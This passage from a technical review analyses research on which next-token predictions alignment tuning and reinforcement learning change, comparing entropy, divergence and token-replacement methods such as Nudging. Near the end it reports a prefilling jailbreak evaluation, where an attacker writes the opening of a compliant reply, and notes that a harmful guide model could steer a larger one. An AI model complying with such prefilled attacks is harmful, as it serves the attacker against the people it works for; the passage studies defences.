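The second headline figure is that flagging 11% of all positions as uncertain catches over 80% of the shifted ones. Fei and colleagues do not say which model or dataset this figure comes from, though they present it alongside the Llama-2 result on GSM8K. If 6% of positions were shifted, which is within Lin and colleagues' range, 44% of the uncertain positions would be shifted, as worked out earlier, compared with 1.3% of the confident ones. An uncertain position would then be over thirty times as likely to shift as a confident one.

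Counting every disagreement could lead to a different conclusion. Suppose a pair of models disagreed at 22.3% of positions, as Lin and colleagues found, and the base model was uncertain, giving its top token a probability below 0.5, at 11% of positions, as Fei and colleagues found. Even if tuning changed the top token at every uncertain position, just over half of the disagreements would be at positions where the base model was not uncertain. The two figures come from different studies and can't strictly be combined, but they show how much the conclusion depends on the rank criterion, which leaves out every change to the base model's second or third choice.

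Fei and colleagues also plotted all nine combinations of model and task, and report that disagreement rose with uncertainty in all of them. The share of uncertain positions probably varies much more than the single figure of 11% suggests. When the team later used the threshold to decide where a small aligned model should supply a token, it supplied 15.7% of the tokens in open-ended answers with Llama-2 at a setting of 0.4, but only 5.5% with Gemma-2. Those answers mix text from two models, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with the 11%. Still, a threshold chosen on one model family may flag far too many or too few positions on another.

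### Signs that the shifts are not random

Fei and colleagues' other measurement is relevant to whether ordinary noise could explain the pattern. At each shifted position, they checked whether the large aligned model's token was among the top three tokens of a much smaller aligned model from the same family.

| Large and small aligned models | GSM8K | MMLU | Open-ended instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
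| Llama-2, 70B and 7B | 82.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-2, 27B and 2B | 87.6% | 58.2% | 59.6% |
| OLMo, 7B and 1B | 38.0% | 42.7% | 46.9% |

By definition, none of these tokens was in the large base model's top three. If tuning had only disturbed the large model's weights at random, we would not expect a separately trained small model to favour the same replacements, so for Llama-2 and Gemma-2 the overlap suggests that the two aligned models learned something in common. The small base model would be a useful control. If many of these tokens were also in its top three, size rather than tuning would explain part of the overlap.

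### The confident positions that the threshold misses

Recall was just over 80%, so at up to a fifth of the shifted positions, the base model gave its top token a probability of at least 0.5. These positions count against the claim that tuning changes what the base model was unsure of. Fei and colleagues concentrate on positions below their threshold, so the kinds of words at the missed positions remain unknown.

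The definitions limit how much probability the base model can give the aligned model's choice at the missed positions. If the base model gives its top token probability P, the second, third and fourth tokens share at most 1 − P, so the fourth can have at most (1 − P)/3. That is one-sixth at P = 0.5 and one-thirtieth at P = 0.9. At every missed position, then, the base model gave some other token at least three times the probability of the aligned model's choice, so these can't be near-ties that a small disturbance would flip.

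Confident predictions that tuning overturns are rare but not negligible. With 5–8% of positions shifted, they would make up as much as 1–1.6% of all positions, or up to three to five in a 300-token answer. The threshold for confidence is lenient, so a base model that gave its top token a probability of 0.55 counts as confident, as does one that gave it 0.99. Breaking down the missed positions by top-1 probability would show how many were near-certain, but the breakdown would also need to include the marginal positions, where tuning can overturn near-certain predictions too.

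### What a new output layer can reproduce

Besides measuring confidence, researchers can test whether tuning makes shallow changes by restricting where in the network the change may happen. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) froze every layer of a base Llama-2 model except the last, the linear layer that turns the model's final internal state into a score for each token. They trained an adjustment to that layer to match Llama-2-Chat's next-token distributions as closely as possible, minimising KL(aligned ‖ base). The adjustment can change the probability of each token, but the earlier layers process the text as they did after pretraining.

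The table shows scores for the base model, the chat model, and the base model with the new output layer, in that order. Lower scores are better for toxicity and harm.

| Benchmark | Llama-2-7B: base → chat / new layer | Llama-2-13B: base → chat / new layer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct answers | 3.7% → 23.0% / 14.0% | 6.6% → 32.4% / 22.6% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 34% → 68% / 66% | 23% → 71% / 55% |
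| Toxigen, toxicity score | 0.77 → 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.85 → 0.00 / 0.00 |
| AdvBench, harm score | 3.84 → 1.00 / 1.00 | 4.34 → 1.00 / 1.00 |

The new layer reproduced all of the improvement in toxicity and in responses to harmful requests. Averaged over both model sizes, it reproduced 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. It recovered 94% of the truthfulness gain in the smaller model but only 67% in the larger one.

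On 100 test answers, the base and chat models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens, as Lin and colleagues had found. The new layer brought the KL divergence close to zero for those tokens. It was less able to remove the differences at later tokens, although they were smaller. The largest changes in a chat model's answers therefore seem to be the easiest to imitate.

An arithmetic problem about pastries shows an error that remained with the new layer. The base model alone added up the three prices per dozen and ignored how many dozen the customer bought. With the new layer, it opened with "To find the total cost" and worked out three correct subtotals ($204, $160 and $330), but added them up to $894 instead of $694, the total the chat model gave. When Chen and colleagues fed the base model the chat model's answer token by token, its top token at the hundreds digit was 8 instead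 of 6. Their list of disagreements includes that digit along with changes such as "solve" to "find" and "The" to "1".

Chen and colleagues did not measure the base model's uncertainty at any token, including that digit, so their result shows how deep a change to the network has to go, not whether the base model was uncertain. A shallow change can still be large. The output layer of Llama-2-7B has about 131 million weights, enough to raise or lower the probability of particular words in a great many contexts.

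To test their view that tuning mostly adds style, Lin and colleagues gave base models a fixed 1,011-token prompt containing general instructions and three sample answers in an assistant's manner. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as clarity, factual accuracy, engagement and safety. Llama-2-7B's average rose from 2.90 to 4.33, close to the chat model's 4.47. But when Chen and colleagues later tried the same prompting method on GSM8K, the 7B model's accuracy rose only from 3.7% to 4.9%, compared with 23.0% for the chat model. Grades for whole responses can therefore be nearly equal even when prompting produces little of the chat model's gain on a test with one right answer. Lin and colleagues do say that mathematics and programming may still need tuning.

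### Tuning also makes the aligned model more certain

The uncertainty discussed so far is the base model's, but tuning also lowers the aligned model's own entropy. An early version of *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon* (Yang and Holtzman, 2025) put the average branching factor at about 12 for Llama-3-70B and about 1.2 for its instruction-tuned version. The later version, cited earlier, reports a smaller average reduction and gives those two figures only for the start of a response. Tuning affected the branching factor more than the model's size, its generation (Llama-2 or Llama-3) or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

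The choice of sampling rule matters less after this narrowing because little probability is left on alternatives. On science and engineering questions from MMLU, Yang and Holtzman switched from cautious sampling settings to unrestricted sampling, which lets unlikely tokens through. The base Llama-3-70B fell from 78.0% to 63.5% correct, while the tuned version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. A tuned 8B model fell further, from 63.0% to 50.5%.

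In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured entropy after each stage of tuning for a model family built on Mistral-7B, using answers to 200 questions from TruthfulQA. The last column of the table converts average entropy into an effective number of choices.

| Model | Training so far | Average entropy, nats | Effective choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Pretraining only | 1.175 | 3.2 |
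| Mistral-7B-SFT-beta | + supervised fine-tuning | 1.055 | 2.9 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | + DPO | 0.776 | 2.2 |

In Liu's measurements, supervised fine-tuning lowered entropy by 10%, and DPO then lowered what remained by 26%, so DPO accounts for about 70% of the total fall. Liu attributes the full 34% fall to DPO, but that figure compares the base model with the model after both stages. The true fall may be larger, because Liu calculated entropy from only the ten most likely tokens, and a base model usually has more probability outside its top ten.

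Each model also wrote its own text, so the averages mix the effect of a narrower distribution at a given position with that of a move towards text that is more predictable throughout. They can't show at which positions the distribution narrowed.

Preference tuning does not always have the same effect either. Liu sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by shared spelling. With the Mistral family, the average number of groups fell at both stages, from 9.3 to 8.6 and then to 8.0. With the Tulu-3 models, built on Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 9.5 to 9.0 after supervised fine-tuning but rose to 9.3 after a final phase that combined DPO with RLVR. With Qwen3-14B, it fell much further, from 9.3 in the base model to 3.6 in the tuned one. The size of the drop evidently depends on the training recipe.

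Tuned models can give a narrower range of answers without losing information. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett attribute much of the apparent loss of diversity to tuned models dropping irrelevant and unhelpful content and writing longer responses, each covering material that a base model would spread over several.

### Why the aligned model's entropy is a poorer map

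Suppose a base model gives ten opening words equal probability, for an entropy of 2.30 nats, and tuning makes it begin with "Sure" 99% of the time. If one other word keeps the remaining 1%, the aligned model's entropy there is 0.056 nats. A closing bracket that the base model already predicted with probability 0.99, and that tuning left alone, can have the same entropy. So can a position where the base model gave one word probability 0.99 and tuning shifted that probability to another word. We can't distinguish these three positions by the aligned model's entropy, but the base model's entropy does separate the opening word from the other two.

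If tuning makes the model confident about the choices it was meant to change, the positions where the aligned model stays uncertain may be ones it was not meant to change, such as the name of a character in a story. Searching for high entropy in the aligned model would then find the wrong positions. When a developer releases only the aligned model, no threshold on its entropy can replace a comparison with the base model.

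The aligned model's entropy is still a modest guide to where the model may be mistaken, though that is a different question from where training changed it. Using Qwen3-14B, Liu found that entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of up to 0.72 on school mathematics and about 0.60 on TruthfulQA.

### Newer chat models

Lin and colleagues' proportions seem to hold up in later work. The trained model from *The Imitation Game* had shares of unshifted and shifted positions close to Llama-2's. The link with uncertainty has been tested less. Nobody appears to have repeated Fei and colleagues' threshold measurement on the chat models of 2025 and 2026, so the evidence still comes from models from 2023 and 2024.

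This may not carry over to Llama-3. Fei and colleagues point out that its post-training aimed to improve mathematics, programming and reasoning as well as conversational style. The tuned 8B model solved 51.9% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, without worked examples, while the base 70B model solved 41.4% with them. When post-training adds such abilities, more of the changed tokens are likely to be digits and reasoning steps, and the base model may have been confidently wrong about some of them.

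### What a fixed text cannot show

All of these token-by-token comparisons run the base model along an answer that the aligned model wrote. After each disagreement, the base model continues from the aligned model's token, which it would not have chosen itself. If disagreements were spread evenly at 22.3% of tokens, the two models writing separately would diverge after about four or five tokens on average. Disagreements cluster at the start, so the models probably diverge sooner. The 77.7% agreement therefore measures how well the base model can follow a good answer, but doesn't estimate how often it would produce one.

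Position in the response may also explain part of the correlation between uncertainty and change. A base model's entropy tends to be high at the start of a response, where little constrains the next token. Shifts are common there too, because chat models open their responses in consistent ways. Fei and colleagues pooled positions from whole answers, so the opening words could account for much of the correlation even if uncertainty were a weak predictor of shifts later in the answer. Comparing uncertain and confident positions at the same distance from the start would test this without new data.

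Counting shifts does not measure their importance. Fei and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several words, joined together. It scored 2.7% because it wrote the letters as capitals and the marking scheme required lower case. With case ignored, it scored 94%. A few changed letters in each answer moved the result by 91 points, whereas a chat model could replace "solve" with "find" in every answer without changing any score. To find out which changes matter, researchers have to alter individual tokens and let the model continue generating from there.

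## Where reinforcement learning changes the next token in reasoning models

Developers use RLVR to train reasoning models to give correct answers, mostly in mathematics. The reward does not measure honesty, harm or tone, so we can't learn directly from these models how training changes a model's values. They are useful here because researchers have measured the link between entropy and divergence more closely in them than in chat models. Their answers also run to thousands of tokens, so the first few words cannot dominate the averages.

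### Most of a chain of thought is nearly certain

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million tokens of reasoning by Qwen3-8B on AIME problems. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.6% of positions and above 0.672 at 20%. At the other 80%, the model's prediction was more certain than an even split between two tokens, which has an entropy of 0.693. The tokens with the highest average entropy were words that redirect or extend an argument, such as "wait", "however" and "suppose". Those with the lowest mostly completed a word, a piece of code or a mathematical expression.

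Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training, so those figures describe an aligned model. To compare with a base model, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B's base version with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, then measured both models' entropy at each token of text written by the trained model. The two models' most uncertain 20% of positions overlapped by 86.7%, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Entropy tended to rise most where the base model was already uncertain and hardly changed where it was confident.

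That stability concerns entropy, though, and a near-certain prediction can reverse without any change in entropy.

### Training on the uncertain tokens alone

For the best-known result in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang and colleagues ranked the tokens in each batch by the entropy of the model being trained and kept the gradient from only the top 20%. The table compares this method with ordinary DAPO by percentage of correct answers.

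| Base model | AIME 2024: all tokens / top 20% | AIME 2025: all tokens / top 20% | Average of six benchmarks: all tokens / top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 / 63.5 | 45.6 / 56.7 | 66.6 / 70.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 / 50.4 | 38.1 / 42.9 | 61.4 / 64.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 / 34.6 | 25.4 / 26.3 | 53.7 / 54.2 |

Training the 8B model on the other 80% of tokens instead gave much worse results. For Llama-3.1-8B, training on the top 20% also beat training on all tokens, but that model first had to be fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers, and its AIME scores stayed so low that Wang and colleagues consider the result less convincing.

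Matching full training with the highest-entropy fifth of tokens is weaker evidence for entropy than it seems, because a random fifth does almost as well. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) reports 42.6% accuracy from training on a random 20% of tokens, against 43.6% for all tokens. A random fifth would include only about a fifth of the high-entropy tokens, or 4% of all tokens. The better evidence is that the larger models did better when trained on only the high-entropy tokens than on all tokens, and that training on the lowest-entropy 80% failed despite using four times as many tokens as a random fifth.

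*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divided the tokens further, by whether the answer was correct and whether the token's entropy was above average. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one group at a time. Training on low-entropy tokens from correct answers took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same average accuracy on AIME 2024 as training on high-entropy tokens from correct answers. Low-entropy updates helped early in training, but the gains soon levelled off.

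Their explanation is a bound. Suppose we learn whether an answer was correct and revise the probabilities of the token at one position accordingly. Averaged over outcomes, the KL divergence of the revised distribution from the original is the mutual information between the token and the reward, which cannot exceed the token's entropy:

$$I(\text{token};\,\text{reward}\mid\text{text so far})\le H(\text{token}\mid\text{text so far})$$

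The token at a confident position can carry little information on average about whether the answer is correct, but the average can hide a large effect. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and only the rarer one leads to a correct answer, learning whether the answer is correct revises these probabilities by 0.056 nats on average, which equals the entropy. If the answer is correct, however, the revision is 4.6 nats, because the rare token goes from 1% to certainty.

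None of these experiments shows where the finished model's predictions changed. All positions share the same weights, so the gradient from one token can change the prediction at another, even if training discarded that other token's gradient.

### Measuring the changes directly

To find where reinforcement learning changes the next token, researchers have to compare the base and trained models' distributions, as *Sparse but Critical* does. Meng and colleagues studied two RLVR versions of Qwen2.5-32B. DAPO had raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to 45%, and SimpleRL, a more restrained method based on GRPO, had raised it to 26%. Each trained model wrote 32 answers per problem, and the base model computed next-token probabilities for the same text. The JS divergence between the base and trained distributions was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL.

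A sampling setting affects these shares. The models generated text with a top-p of 0.7, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 70% of the probability, and Meng and colleagues computed the divergence on those tokens. If both models give the same token a probability of at least 0.7, the divergence is zero, even if training raised that probability from 0.72 to 0.99. With two possible tokens, the JS divergence between the full distributions would be 0.09. The cutoff can also exaggerate a change. If training raises the top token from 0.69 to 0.71, the base model keeps a second token and the trained model doesn't, which gives a divergence of 0.12. When Meng and colleagues repeated the measurement with full distributions, the great majority of positions still showed almost no change.

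They then compared the base model's entropy at positions with a JS divergence below and above 0.1. Below 0.1, the base model was mostly confident, though it was uncertain at some positions. Above 0.1, SimpleRL's changes fell mainly where base entropy was high, while DAPO's covered a wide range of entropy, including positions where the base model had been confident.

Truncation cannot explain DAPO's changes at near-certain positions. If the base model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the truncated divergence stays at zero until the trained model gives that token less than 0.7. Training must therefore have overturned or seriously weakened the base model's predictions there. The overturned predictions belong in the "evidence against the claim" cell of the four-case table.

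It is harder to say how common changes are at positions where the base model was confident. The published histograms show how uncertain the base model was at the changed positions, but not what share of confident positions changed. Confident positions are so numerous that even a low rate of change among them could produce a large count at the low-entropy end of the histogram.

Meng and colleagues report how unlikely the new top tokens were under the base model. Where the divergence exceeded 0.1, about 5% of DAPO's top tokens had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. Fewer than 17% of DAPO's positions had more than a near-zero divergence, so such unlikely tokens became the top choice at less than 0.9% of all positions. This figure only roughly counts the confident predictions that training overturned, because it can include positions where the base distribution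 was flat, and it misses cases where a token at 0.05 displaces one at 0.95.

Most changes reordered the base model's leading candidates. At the high-divergence positions, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. It was also the base model's top token about 30% of the time. Fewer than a fifth of DAPO's high-divergence positions would therefore count as shifted under Lin and colleagues' rank criterion.

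As in chat models, average divergence was highest near the start of the response. It fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Single responses followed this pattern much less closely, with large changes scattered throughout. The type of word was also a poor predictor of divergence. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but the great majority of its occurrences had low divergence.

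### One training setting changes the answer

Among other differences, DAPO drops SimpleRL's penalty for drifting from the starting model and lets an unlikely token's probability rise faster. Algorithms of this kind sample a batch of answers and then update the model in several small steps. For each token, they track the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled. Once a rewarded token's ratio passes 1 + ε, clipping removes its gradient until the next batch. The usual ε is 0.2, and DAPO raises it to 0.28.

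The upper limit only restrains tokens whose probability is low enough to rise past it. A token at 0.9 can't reach 1.2 times its probability, because that would exceed 1, but one at 0.01 is limited to about 0.012 after one batch, or 0.0128 under DAPO. A token that rose by the full allowance in every batch would take about 34 batches to climb from 0.001 to 0.5 under the 1.2 limit and about 25 under DAPO's. These figures are rough, because a single step can overshoot the limit and other tokens' gradients also move the probability.

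Meng and colleagues isolated the effect of this limit by comparing two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with DAPO, one with a limit of 0.2 and the other with 0.28. Training with 0.2 changed fewer positions, mostly ones where the base model was uncertain. With 0.28, a larger share of the changed positions had low base entropy, and training promoted more tokens that had low probability under the base model. The largest divergences, however, were greater with 0.2.

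RLVR's tendency to change mainly uncertain positions may be much weaker in one training run than in another on the same data. The stronger 32B model also overrode confident predictions more often, and Meng and colleagues suggest that these rare overrides may matter for reasoning.

Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions than either form of RLVR. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 examples distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Divergence was higher throughout the fine-tuned model's responses than under DAPO, and more of its preferred tokens came from outside the base model's top three. In a separate comparison with the same amount of data and number of steps, fine-tuning also moved the weights 2.4 times as far as reinforcement learning in the 32B model and 6.9 times as far in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Post-training therefore does not always produce sparse changes.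 One likely reason for the difference is that RLVR trains the model on its own samples, whereas this fine-tuning data came from a different model.

### Can the base model's uncertainty find the changes?

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a simpler pattern than Meng and colleagues' DAPO results. It finds that the base model and an RL-trained one disagree at "precisely the high-entropy positions", and it selects the top few percent of positions by the base model's entropy. Counting disagreements makes this result more likely, because small changes in probability can easily flip the model's top choice when two tokens are nearly tied.

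Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested detection more systematically. They had Qwen3-4B's base model write 16 answers to each of 60 AIME problems, then scored the text with a version trained by GRPO. They labelled the 10% of positions with the largest KL divergence between the two models and checked how well they could identify these positions using measurements from the base model alone. The table gives the AUROC for each measurement.

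| Score | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.945 | 0.960 |
| Top-1 probability | 0.945 | 0.963 |
| Relative position in the response | 0.547 | 0.572 |
| Classifier using six base-model measurements | 0.969 | 0.980 |

Entropy and top-1 probability were equally good at predicting where reinforcement learning changes the next token, so the simpler measure, top-1 probability, is enough for this purpose. Relative position was hardly better than guessing. Position therefore does not explain the correlation between uncertainty and change in these long answers, though in chat models the opening words might account for much of it.

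The classifier makes more mistakes in use than an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98 suggests. At 90% recall, its precision was 0.54 on AIME 2024 and 0.62 on AIME 2025. Out of every 100 positions, it would flag about 17 on AIME 2024 or 15 on AIME 2025, including nine of the ten labelled ones. Missing one position in every 100 adds up to about 32 in a base-model answer of average length. Some of these missed positions could be the confident predictions that training overturned, but the AUROC doesn't measure that.

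A label that always marks 10% of positions also covers many modest changes. In text that combined the same two models' choices, their top tokens differed at only about 4% of positions. So at many of the labelled positions, the top token probably stayed the same and only its probability changed.

Rounding error could still explain the high scores, because in Khan and colleagues' test entropy was almost as good at identifying the tokens that quantisation flipped. Zhang and colleagues show that the base model's entropy is a good predictor of where large shifts in probability occur, but without a noise control they can't show that reinforcement learning specifically targets uncertain positions.

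### Why the label matters so much

Zhang and colleagues' results depended heavily on how they defined a change. One alternative label marked every position where the trained model's top token differed from the token the base model had sampled. The sampled token's log-probability predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.993, but the label's definition nearly guarantees a high score. If the base model samples its second choice, the label usually counts a change even when the two models are identical.

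Another label was based on the signed log-probability difference, and counted as positive the 10% of sampled tokens whose log-probability had fallen most or risen least. With this label, the best single measurement scored only 0.63 on 1,324 problems from MATH. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same models and text but labelled the tokens by KL divergence, entropy scored 0.95.

They attribute the drop to noise in the signed label, since most sampled tokens had become more likely after training. This noise could make even a good detector score badly. Suppose training clearly lowered the probability of only 3% of tokens, a figure invented for illustration. A label that marks 10% of tokens would then also include 7% that barely moved. If entropy detects the real 3% with an AUROC of 0.95 and the other 7% only at chance, the combined score is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.64.

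The signed label also depends on which token the base model sampled. If training moves a distribution from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.95, 0.05), the first token's log-probability rises by 0.17 and the second's falls by 1.39. The same position can count as changed in one sample and unchanged in another, even though its entropy and KL divergence are the same in both. This dependence on the sampled token can't be the whole explanation, because one of the measurements was that token's probability.

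An AUROC for "where training changed the model" therefore means little without knowing how change was labelled. The KL label is suited to finding where the distribution moved. For finding which tokens training discouraged, the 0.63 is closer to the relevant figure, though a cut-off at a fixed size of change would be a fairer test than the lowest 10%.

### The size of a change and its direction

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* mainly argues that entropy and KL divergence measure magnitude but not direction. KL divergence measures how far the distribution moved, but not whether training favoured a particular token. Entropy is even further from measuring direction, because it describes one model's uncertainty and involves no comparison. The paper proposes using the signed log-probability difference instead.

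The paper's strongest evidence comes from replacing some of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices. Selecting positions by signed difference recovered the trained model's accuracy with the fewest replacements, followed by KL divergence and then base entropy. At about 8% of tokens replaced, the positions selected by entropy were mostly connecting words such as "Thus", while those selected by the other two measures included more mathematical symbols. This is consistent with the finding that DAPO also changes predictions the base model made with high confidence.

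Entropy is at a disadvantage in this comparison, however, because the other two measures require the trained model. Even a good prediction of where training will change a token doesn't identify the new token. The base model's accuracy did not improve when Zhang and colleagues had it resample at the positions their classifier flagged.

The same paper attributes the sparse changes to gradient size. As in supervised fine-tuning, an unlikely token produces a much larger gradient than a likely one, but the position's entropy is the same whichever token is sampled. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) proposes choosing training tokens with a score that combines entropy and the sampled token's probability, which would distinguish likely from unlikely tokens at the same position.

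A training experiment suggests that the rare draws matter. When *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* limited sampling during training to a top-p of 0.95, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was substantially less accurate afterward. At any position where the model gave its top token a probability of at least 0.95, this filter left only that token to sample. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from confident predictions that training could no longer correct, though the filter also removed unlikely tokens at uncertain positions.

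High entropy does not always mark a useful choice, either. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) argues that it mainly reflects uncertainty and doesn't identify a direction worth exploring. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), failed answers had higher token entropy than successful ones across six training objectives and two model sizes. A model may be uncertain because two methods would both work, or because its reasoning has gone wrong. He et al. use the reward to set the direction, reinforcing uncertain tokens in correct answers and discouraging them in wrong ones.

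Researchers still disagree about how to treat uncertain tokens during training. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that some prioritise them to encourage exploration, while others suppress them to make gradients less noisy. Comparing scores has not resolved the disagreement, because opposite choices can both improve them. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* reports an average of 42.1% for ordinary DAPO, 43.8% with extra weight on unlikely tokens and 43.1% with extra weight on likely ones. Meng and colleagues raised their own DAPO average from 42.5% to 45.1% by giving more weight to the tokens whose distributions were changing most, and to 44.9% by favouring those changing least.

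## Experiments that replace tokens only where models are uncertain or disagree

Token-replacement experiments test which differences between two models affect the finished answer. One model generates text, another source supplies the token at selected positions, and the first model continues from the altered text. If replacing a few tokens raises a base model to its aligned version's accuracy, the other changes made by training were not needed to reach that accuracy.

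Each experiment needs a trigger, a rule for when to replace a token. An uncertainty trigger uses only the writing model's own next-token distribution, so it works even if nobody has trained an aligned version of that model. A divergence trigger compares the writing model with its aligned version at every position. It therefore can't substitute for training the aligned version, but it is the better tool for finding out which of training's changes matter.

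### How Nudging works

Fei and colleagues' nudging method pairs a large base model with a much smaller aligned model, the guide, and generates the answer in a loop.

1. The base model computes its next-token distribution. If its top-1 probability reaches a threshold, the algorithm adds the top token and starts again.
2. If the probability is below the threshold, the guide continues the text for up to 16 tokens.
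3. If the guide's continuation ends the answer, the algorithm keeps all of it and stops. Otherwise it keeps only the first word, and the base model resumes.

The algorithm inserts whole words because the base model can turn a fragment into a different word. On school mathematics problems, the Llama-2 guide mostly opened with "Sure", which the base model completed as "Surely", and the answers that followed were usually worse. Inserting whole words also lets the two models use different tokenizers.

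The table gives average scores, in per cent, on 11 benchmarks covering mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles and general knowledge.

| | Llama-2 (70B, guide 7B) | Gemma-2 (27B, guide 2B) | OLMo (7B, guide 1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model alone | 33.8 | 12.4 | 28.9 |
| Guide alone | 42.5 | 55.7 | 31.3 |
| Large aligned model | 56.7 | 74.4 | 39.2 |
| Nudging | 57.9 | 70.3 | 40.8 |

The guide supplied about 10% of the tokens in most cases and about 5% with Gemma-2. Fei and colleagues report that this 5% recovers 93% of the large aligned model's performance. That figure matches the share of the gap between the large base and large aligned models that Nudging closes. But the Gemma-2 guide closes 70% of that gap when it writes the whole answer, so adding the base model raises the share from 70% to 93%.

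The base models' own scores may also be too low. For mathematics, the grader takes the last number in the response as the answer, but a base model often follows its answer with another question. If that question contains a number, the grader would take that number instead. Nudging lets the guide end the response, so part of the gain may come from stopping before another question appears.

Stopping can't explain all of it. In a problem about slices of apple, Llama-2's base model added 1 + 1 + 1 and answered 3. The nudged answer began with "Great, let's solve this problem step by step" and reached the correct total of 6. On the task of joining the last letters of words, Gemma-2's base model scored 6.7% alone and its guide scored 4.7% alone, but together they scored 86%, compared with 82% for the large aligned model.

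Fei and colleagues also compared Nudging with proxy tuning, which adjusts the large base model's distribution at every position by the difference between a small aligned model and its own base version. On a smaller sample of questions, proxy tuning averaged 53.2% with Llama-2, 61.2% with Gemma-2 and 36.3% with OLMo, against 58.0%, 70.9% and 42.0% for Nudging. These averages are limited evidence that confident positions are best left alone, because proxy tuning ideally needs full distributions and this version had only the 100 most likely tokens from each model. Proxy tuning also did slightly better than Nudging on some tests, including GSM8K with Gemma-2. The main experiments used the thresholds that gave the best results, 0.4 for Llama-2 and 0.3 for the other two families, although anything from 0.2 to 0.5 worked fairly well.

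GPT-4o rated the nudged models about as highly as the aligned ones on open-ended and safety-critical instructions, and the nudged models were much safer than the base models. Fei and colleagues warn that a guide trained to be harmful could steer a large model in the same way. They did not thoroughly test whether Nudging helps with hallucination or with conflicting human values.

The method also depends on the base model having the abilities the task needs. With Llama-3, a nudged 70B base model often did worse than its 8B guide alone, which Fei and colleagues attribute to the abilities Llama-3 gains in post-training. A guide can also make a partly correct answer worse. Prompted for a sentence of words starting with Y, Llama-2's base model produced a string of such words on its own but wrote "You are a helpful assistant" with Nudging.

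### Other ways to fill the uncertain positions

Three methods from 2026 keep an uncertainty trigger but choose the replacement differently. In *To Intervene or Not*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) first ran Nudging with new pairings of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Some guide models helped the base model and others made it much worse. Pairs in which the guide inserted more words tended to score lower, and this correlation was statistically significant on three of six benchmarks.

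They suggest that the guide may be unsure at the same positions as the base model and supply a bad word, which makes the text harder to continue and triggers more insertions. A poorly matched pair could produce the same correlation without this feedback loop. When Gan and colleagues capped insertions at 15% of tokens, accuracy fell for all four pairs tested, so frequent insertion does seem to be more a symptom than a cause.

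They then made the guide's influence depend on its own confidence. Where the base model's top-1 probability is below 0.4, their method, BlendIn, takes a weighted average of the two models' distributions and picks the most likely token. The guide's weight is its top-1 probability divided by the sum of both models' top-1 probabilities, plus a small bonus if the guide's token is also plausible under the base model. If the models share a vocabulary, this average always selects the guide's top token when the guide gives it a probability above about 0.63, so it can select a different token only where the guide is uncertain too.

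The benefit was small. Gan and colleagues report improvements of up to 50% on samples of 100 questions, but the largest was a rise in accuracy from 10% to 15%. On the full test sets, no pair gained more than two percentage points, and every gain was within the 95% confidence intervals. These results give little reason to think that checking the guide's certainty solves the problem of bad guides.

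In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) replace the guide with a reward model, a network that scores responses. The writing model is already aligned, so its own entropy triggers each insertion. At an uncertain position, the method uses the reward model's gradient to find the token most likely to raise the score. The writing model then continues to the next uncertain position. The method tries several versions of this segment and keeps the one with the highest reward.

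Lin and Zhang tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful requests in which an attacker had already written the first words of a compliant reply. The attack succeeded 54.0% of the time against the model alone and 26.2% with the method. Choosing the best of 64 complete responses reduced the success rate to 34.3%. The next table shows how the entropy threshold affected results on the first 100 prompts.

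| Entropy threshold | Share of tokens inserted | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 16.2% | 25% |
| 1.50 | 9.7% | 26% |
| 1.75 | 8.5% | 30% |
| 2.00 | 6.3% | 38% |
| 2.50 | 3.1% | 38% |

When Lin and Zhang used top-1 probability as the trigger instead of entropy, attack success rose from 26% to 32%. They conclude that entropy finds the critical positions better. But the comparison doesn't ensure that both triggers inserted the same number of tokens, and the table shows how much that number matters. If the top-1 trigger fired slightly less often, that could explain the whole difference. Accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions also fell, from 95.0% to 91.0% and from 54.0% to 52.4%, but the number of insertions may have differed there too.

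### Entropy against random positions

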